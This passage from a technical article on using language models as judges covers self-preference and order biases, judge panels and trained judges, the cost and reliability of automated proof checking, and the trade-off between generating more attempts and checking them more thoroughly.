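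All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The figure was 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B. Judges also ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than other judges did, though this average includes their own answers. The answers were anonymous, and revealing the models' names slightly reduced the bias.

The bias also appeared in simulated consultations with patients, averaging 0.5 to 0.6 places. Some of it may reflect shared medical opinions, since a model that favors a treatment will tend to recommend it when answering and approve of it when judging. Physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so we don't yet know which judges' rankings are closest to theirs.

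Awuni and colleagues found that model judges favored responses from their own model family, even when no judge assessed its own answers. Judges from four older open model families gave these responses 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did. The preference shrank by 61% when the researchers accounted for how predictable the text was to each judge. Familiar wording may therefore explain much of the preference, although this kind of analysis can't prove it.

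### What the remedies recover

Splitting a verdict into separate criteria reduces some of these biases. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using instructions that a program could check, such as "use no commas". Judges showed much weaker self-preference when they checked criteria than when they compared two responses directly. But self-preference was about as weak when they gave each response a single overall score, so most of the benefit may come from judging each response on its own.

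Ansari and colleagues found something similar. Their judges ranked answers side by side, and removing the five written criteria only raised the bias from 1.22 to 1.26 places. Some self-preference also remains when judges use criteria. Pombal and colleagues found that it shifted models' scores on HealthBench by up to 10 points, and that GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points compared with a panel of judges.

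Bias from the order in which responses are shown is the easiest to remove, because a developer can show each pair in both orders and average the results. Lukassen and colleagues tried this with eight judges that output probabilities instead of written verdicts. Accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +3.8 points, so removing the bias did not make the judges much more accurate.

When a judge gives only a verdict, a pair on which it contradicts itself counts as a tie. This happened with 55.4% of Awuni and colleagues' pairs. Newer judges would produce far fewer such ties.

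Panels of judges help if their members make different mistakes. Suppose each of five judges is right 80% of the time and the majority decides. With independent errors, the panel is right 94% of the time. But if the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.5, the panel is right only 82% of the time, according to the model of shared errors in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*.

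Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five model families was at least as accurate as its members and had less self-preference, though it still had some. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, changing the make-up of a panel that represented the families equally changed 18.5% of outcomes.

Developers can also train a model specifically to judge. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a family of judges called FARE on 2.5 million examples of five kinds of judging, including comparing two responses, finding errors in single steps, and checking answers with or without a reference. The model wrote four evaluations of each example, and the researchers kept one that reached the right verdict, if any did. They then trained the model on these evaluations and repeated the process with new examples.

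On JudgeBench, where a judge had to pick the better of two answers whichever order they were shown in, the 20-billion-parameter version of FARE scored 64.3%. The general model of the same size, gpt-oss-20B, scored 59.4%, and GPT-5 scored 84.9%. Training therefore closed about a fifth of the gap to GPT-5. Most of FARE's tests involve reasoning, mathematics, code or software tools, so they provide little evidence of how well it judges stories or tactful advice.

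The same method needs a "right" verdict for each example, and in matters of taste that verdict depends on whom the developer asks. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) instead trained judges to predict how individual experts would rate stories, and its method did this better than ordinary fine-tuning. Such a judge can treat two readers' opposite verdicts as equally valid, but a developer using it to train a writing model still has to choose whose taste to reward.

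## What extensive checking costs

Repeated runs, swapped orders and panels all make verdicts more reliable by calling judge models more times. A single hard proof problem can take thousands of calls.

Each call also takes more work when the judge has no reference solution. If a proof skips a step, the judge has to decide whether the step is true and easy to fill in or the argument fails there, which often means reconstructing part of the proof. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, a study led by researchers at NVIDIA, GPT-OSS-120B used an average of 12,650 tokens to judge a competition proof without a marking scheme and 6,672 with one. The marking scheme made less difference for the smaller Qwen3-30B, reducing its use from 6,150 tokens to 4,796.

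A judge can read a proof at length and still miss a subtle fault. Suppose a proof shows that A > B and C > D, and concludes that A − C > B − D. The conclusion fails for 5 > 4 and 3 > 0, because 2 is not greater than 4, though the step looks like ordinary algebra. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, describe two common ways judges miss errors. A judge may repeat the faulty reasoning and approve it, or it may fill a gap itself, as MiniMax also found.

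They then had a coding agent search for prompts that would prevent this. Using twelve prompts together, GPT-OSS-120B found nearly all of the errors in 140 wrong proofs, while with the strictest single prompt it found 108. The model could recognise most of the errors, but not reliably in one reading. The extra readings took more computation, and some of the prompts also led the model to reject many correct proofs, up to 37% of them.

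### DeepSeekMath-V2's search

Shao and colleagues used repeated checking on a much larger scale when DeepSeekMath-V2 attempted its hardest contest problems. The search works as follows:

1. The model writes 64 proofs of the problem, and then 64 separate analyses of each proof.
2. The 64 proofs with the highest average scores go on to the next round. Each is paired with 8 of its analyses, preferably ones that report a fault.
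3. For each pair, the model writes a revised proof that tries to fix the reported faults. The revised proofs join the pool.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for up to 16 rounds, or until one proof passes all 64 of its checks.

The search therefore starts with 64 × 64 = 4,096 checks, and each round adds 64 × 8 = 512 new proofs. Shao and colleagues don't give a total number of checks, but it can be estimated. If every revised proof also gets 64 checks, as the stopping rule suggests, each round adds 32,768 checks, and a search that ran for all 16 rounds would need about 528,000. The search presumably stops much sooner on easier problems.

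Besides selecting a proof, the checks gave the model specific faults to fix and helped show when the search had failed. On problems it didn't fully solve, the model usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

### Cheap judges and expensive judges

How much 4,096 checks cost depends mostly on the judge. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, compared three cheap open models with two frontier models on 200 olympiad proofs from IMO-GradingBench. A proof passed if it scored at least 6 out of 7. The table shows how often some of the judges agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision, and what each grading cost in May 2026:

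| Judge | Agreement with humans | Cost per grading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | $0.0016 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | $0.0035 |
| Majority of three cheap judges | 85.5% | $0.0087 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | $0.162 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (default setting) | 84.0% | $0.035 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | $0 |

GPT-OSS-120B judged the proofs about as well as Claude Opus 4.7, at about a hundredth of the cost. Its score of 87.5% was the best of four runs, which averaged 85.1%. A sample of 200 proofs is too small to rank judges this close together, but the results make it unlikely that GPT-OSS-120B was much worse.

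Longer reasoning didn't always improve agreement with humans. Gemini 3.1 Pro used about four times as many reasoning tokens at its high setting, but its agreement stayed at 84.0%. On a different sample, raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved its agreement from 72% to 84%.

Grayzel also ran the three cheap judges on all 1,000 proofs in the benchmark and compared two ways of combining their verdicts. The published rates imply that a majority vote accepted about 311 of the 341 right proofs, along with 107 wrong ones. Requiring all three judges to agree reduced this to 265 right proofs and 45 wrong ones. Unanimity therefore raised precision (the share of accepted proofs that are right) from 74.4% to 85.5% but lowered recall (the share of right proofs that are accepted) from 91.2% to 77.7%. That is a good trade for a developer who can generate more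 attempts, though about one in seven of the accepted proofs was still wrong.

All of these judges had a reference solution, and Grayzel does not claim that the results carry over to judging without one. The NVIDIA study gives some idea of how much this matters. On one set of proofs, a marking scheme raised Qwen3-30B's precision from 39% to 61% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 74% to 80%, but on another set it made little difference for either model.

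Naik and colleagues tested how well models judge olympiad proofs without reference answers, using proofs from three datasets. The weakest small model, Qwen3.5-35B, had a balanced accuracy of 76.6%, compared with 87.7% for the best frontier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models were also less consistent. The share of proofs on which a judge gave the same verdict three times was up to 25 points lower for small models than for frontier models.

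Calling the cheaper model repeatedly made up much of the difference. Naik and colleagues built a panel from a single model by calling it 12 times, five times with a general grading prompt and once with each of seven specialised prompts. One specialised prompt tells the model to check whether the conditions of every cited theorem hold. The panel accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 calls accept it. On one dataset, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the frontier models. Because Qwen3.5-35B costs a hundredth as much as those models, 12 calls to it are still cheaper than one call to them.

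It is less clear whether the panel catches as many wrong proofs as a frontier judge. Naik and colleagues report false acceptance rates of 14% for GPT-OSS-120B with the panel and 5% for GPT-5.2, but they describe the 14% as the lower rate, so one of the numbers may be a misprint.

At Grayzel's prices, the first 4,096 checks in DeepSeek's search would cost $6.55 with GPT-OSS-120B and $664 with Claude Opus 4.7. If the search ran for all 16 rounds with 64 checks per proof, it would cost about $845 and $86,000, respectively. These figures are only illustrative, because DeepSeek used its own model and a judge without a reference solution would probably need more tokens per check than Grayzel's judges did.

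### Requiring every check to pass

DeepSeek's stopping rule requires a proof to pass all 64 checks, so a single reported flaw is enough to reject it. This is a strict form of what Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) call pessimistic verification in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*.

The pessimistic rule, which rejects a proof if any reading finds an error, works better than a majority vote when errors are hard to see. If a judge notices an error in only one reading out of ten, 50 independent readings will almost certainly include a rejection, but a majority vote would still accept the proof. In Huang and colleagues' tests, majority voting hardly improved the judge, while the pessimistic rule kept improving it as they added readings.

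The drawback is that right proofs have to survive every reading too. GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 78.9% of right proofs and rejected 73.3% of wrong ones on AdvancedMathBench. If repeated checks at these rates were independent, a right proof would pass $n$ of them with probability $0.789^n$ and a wrong one with probability $0.267^n$. The last two columns assume that 20% of the attempts are right:

| Checks a proof must pass | Right proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that are right | Attempts per accepted proof |
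|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.9% | 26.7% | 42% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 62.3% | 7.1% | 69% | 5.5 |
| 4 | 38.8% | 0.5% | 95% | 12 |
| 8 | 15.0% | 0.003% | 99.9% | 33 |

Eight checks would reject almost every wrong proof, but also 85% of the correct ones. The generator would have to write 33 proofs for each one accepted, so strict checking also increases the computation needed for solving.

Repeated checks of the same proof are not independent, because the verdict depends partly on the proof and partly on chance. A judge that always gave the same verdict on the same proof could have the average rates in the table if it rejected the 21.1% of correct proofs that use some notation it treats as an error, and accepted the 26.7% of wrong proofs whose errors it can't recognise. Eight readings would then give the same result as one. Actual judges fall somewhere between this case and independence.

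DeepSeek's results also suggest that repeated checks of the same proof are not independent. At a pass rate of 78.9%, a correct proof would pass 64 independent checks about once in four million tries. Yet on every problem that DeepSeekMath-V2 fully solved, a proof passed all 64. Even a 50% chance of passing 64 independent checks would require a judge that rejects correct proofs only about 1% of the time. DeepSeek's judge may have been that accurate on these proofs, but it probably also tended to repeat its verdicts. If so, 64 passes are much weaker evidence than 64 independent passes would be.

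Reading the same proof in different ways makes the checks less alike. Huang and colleagues got their best results by having the judge read the whole proof, then concentrate on each half, and then on each quarter. The process stops once a check finds an error, so bad proofs use few calls. On the 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench, GPT-5-mini gave these results:

| Method | Right proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted |
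|---|---|---|
| One reading | 92% | 34% |
| Up to seven readings, whole proof and parts | 85% | 18% |

Seven independent readings, each as accurate as the single reading, would have accepted 55% of the right proofs and almost none of the wrong ones. This comparison is rough because most of the readings covered only part of a proof, but the extra readings rejected far fewer proofs, both right and wrong, than independence would predict.

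Some of the proofs counted as wrongly rejected may really contain errors. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that human graders had marked correct but GPT-5 had rejected under the pessimistic rule. In 9 of them, they thought GPT-5 had found a critical error that the graders had missed, and in 9 more a minor one. The other 2 objections were nonsense. For the much weaker Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. The pessimistic rule therefore suits a judge whose objections are usually sound.

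Splitting a proof into steps can also cause a verifier to reject many correct proofs. The NVIDIA researchers had GPT-OSS-120B judge every step of a proof separately and accepted the proof only if all the steps passed. Precision rose from 74% to 89%, but recall fell from 79% to 36%. Their method judged each step in a single pass at one fixed level of detail, and a long proof gave it many chances to mark a correct step as wrong.

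### Choosing among several attempts

A developer who only needs the best of several attempts can use a less demanding test. The judge only has to decide whether an attempt is better than the others, not whether it is good enough.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (July 2026) gets more information from each reading by averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. An ordinary judge that scores attempts from 1 to 5 reports only its most probable score. Suppose it gives one attempt a 90% chance of deserving a 5 and a 10% chance of deserving a 4, and gives another attempt 60% and 40%. Both receive a 5. The weighted averages are 4.9 and 4.6, so the first attempt wins without another reading.

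Terminal-Bench V2 is a set of tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Given one successful and one failed attempt at a task, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the successful one 74.7% of the time after a single reading with averaged probabilities. An ordinary judge needed 16 readings to do about as well. Taking 16 readings with averaged probabilities raised accuracy only to 77.5%, because the judge kept making the same mistakes on the harder pairs.

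Better reasoning improved accuracy more than repeated readings did. When Gemini scored a pair using GPT-5.5's analysis of it, accuracy was 80.1% after one reading and only 81.2% after sixteen.

Comparing every pair of attempts is also wasteful. In another experiment, the researchers collected 20 attempts at each task, of which 52.6% succeeded on average. Comparing all the pairs took 13,111 comparisons, and the chosen attempts succeeded 67.4% of the time. A tournament that compared each attempt with two neighbours, and then with the early leader, reached 65.8% with 2,570 comparisons. It achieved about nine-tenths of the improvement with about a fifth of the comparisons.

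The NVIDIA researchers similarly reduced the amount of checking needed for proofs. For one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, GPT-OSS-120B wrote 256 proofs. The model narrowed these to 16 in a knockout tournament, comparing two proofs at a time, then judged each of the 16 separately 32 times. If the knockout stops as soon as 16 proofs remain, the procedure takes 752 calls (240 comparisons and 512 judgments). Judging all 256 proofs 32 times would take 8,192 calls, and comparing every pair would take 32,640.

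This procedure chose a correct proof half the time, while the baseline that used only comparisons never did. The test covered only one problem, which the researchers picked because the model could just about solve it. In their broader tests of proof selection, the benefit of more judgments levelled off at around 32 per proof.

### Another check or another attempt

To end up with a right answer, a system has to produce one and then choose it. If $q$ is the chance that at least one attempt is right, and $s$ is the chance that the system picks a right attempt when there is one, then

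$$P(\text{success}) = q \cdot s.$$

More attempts raise $q$, and better checking raises $s$. On Terminal-Bench V2, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 83.1% of tasks with one attempt. With five attempts, at least one succeeded on 92.1% of tasks. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* chose a successful attempt on 86.5% of all tasks, so $s$ was about 94%. A perfect judge would have added 5.6 points, but no judge could have helped with the 7.9% of tasks on which all five attempts failed.

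Because the two chances multiply, the next dollar is best spent on whichever it raises by the larger proportion. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of being right, a sixth attempt raises $q$, the chance that at least one is right, from 41% to 47%. That is a relative gain of 14%, and few extra checks could raise the other chance by as much. After 50 attempts, $q$ is already 99.5%, so another attempt adds almost nothing and may even do harm by producing a wrong proof that the judge rates highly. Almost any check that improves the choice is then worth more than another attempt.

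The olympiad results include examples of both situations. On the USA olympiad problem, the 256 proofs included correct ones that comparisons alone failed to pick out, so the extra judgments were well spent. Huang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro attempt the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad in three ways:

| Method | Score out of 42 | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no checking | 13 | 129,000 |
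| Revision after 12 readings of the whole proof | 17 | 1,310,000 |
| Revision after readings of the whole proof and its parts | 22 | 985,000 |

The better method of checking gained 9 points but used nearly eight times as many tokens. Most of the gain came from problem 3, where the score rose from 0 to 7. All three methods scored zero on problems 2 and 6. The experiment doesn't show whether eight fresh attempts would have been a better use of the same tokens. Those attempts would still have needed a judge to choose among them.

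Another check also adds little if it repeats the mistakes of the earlier ones. In a separate test, the NVIDIA researchers gave GPT-5 48 proofs of the two hardest problems from the same USA olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, and GPT-5 accepted 7 of them. Neither taking a majority of five verdicts nor supplying a reference solution solved the problem. More attempts by the same generator would probably have produced more wrong proofs for GPT-5 to accept. In a case like this, a different kind of check makes more sense, such as review by a human expert or a proof in Lean, even though EquiVM's agents took 6 to 35 hours to write each formal proof.
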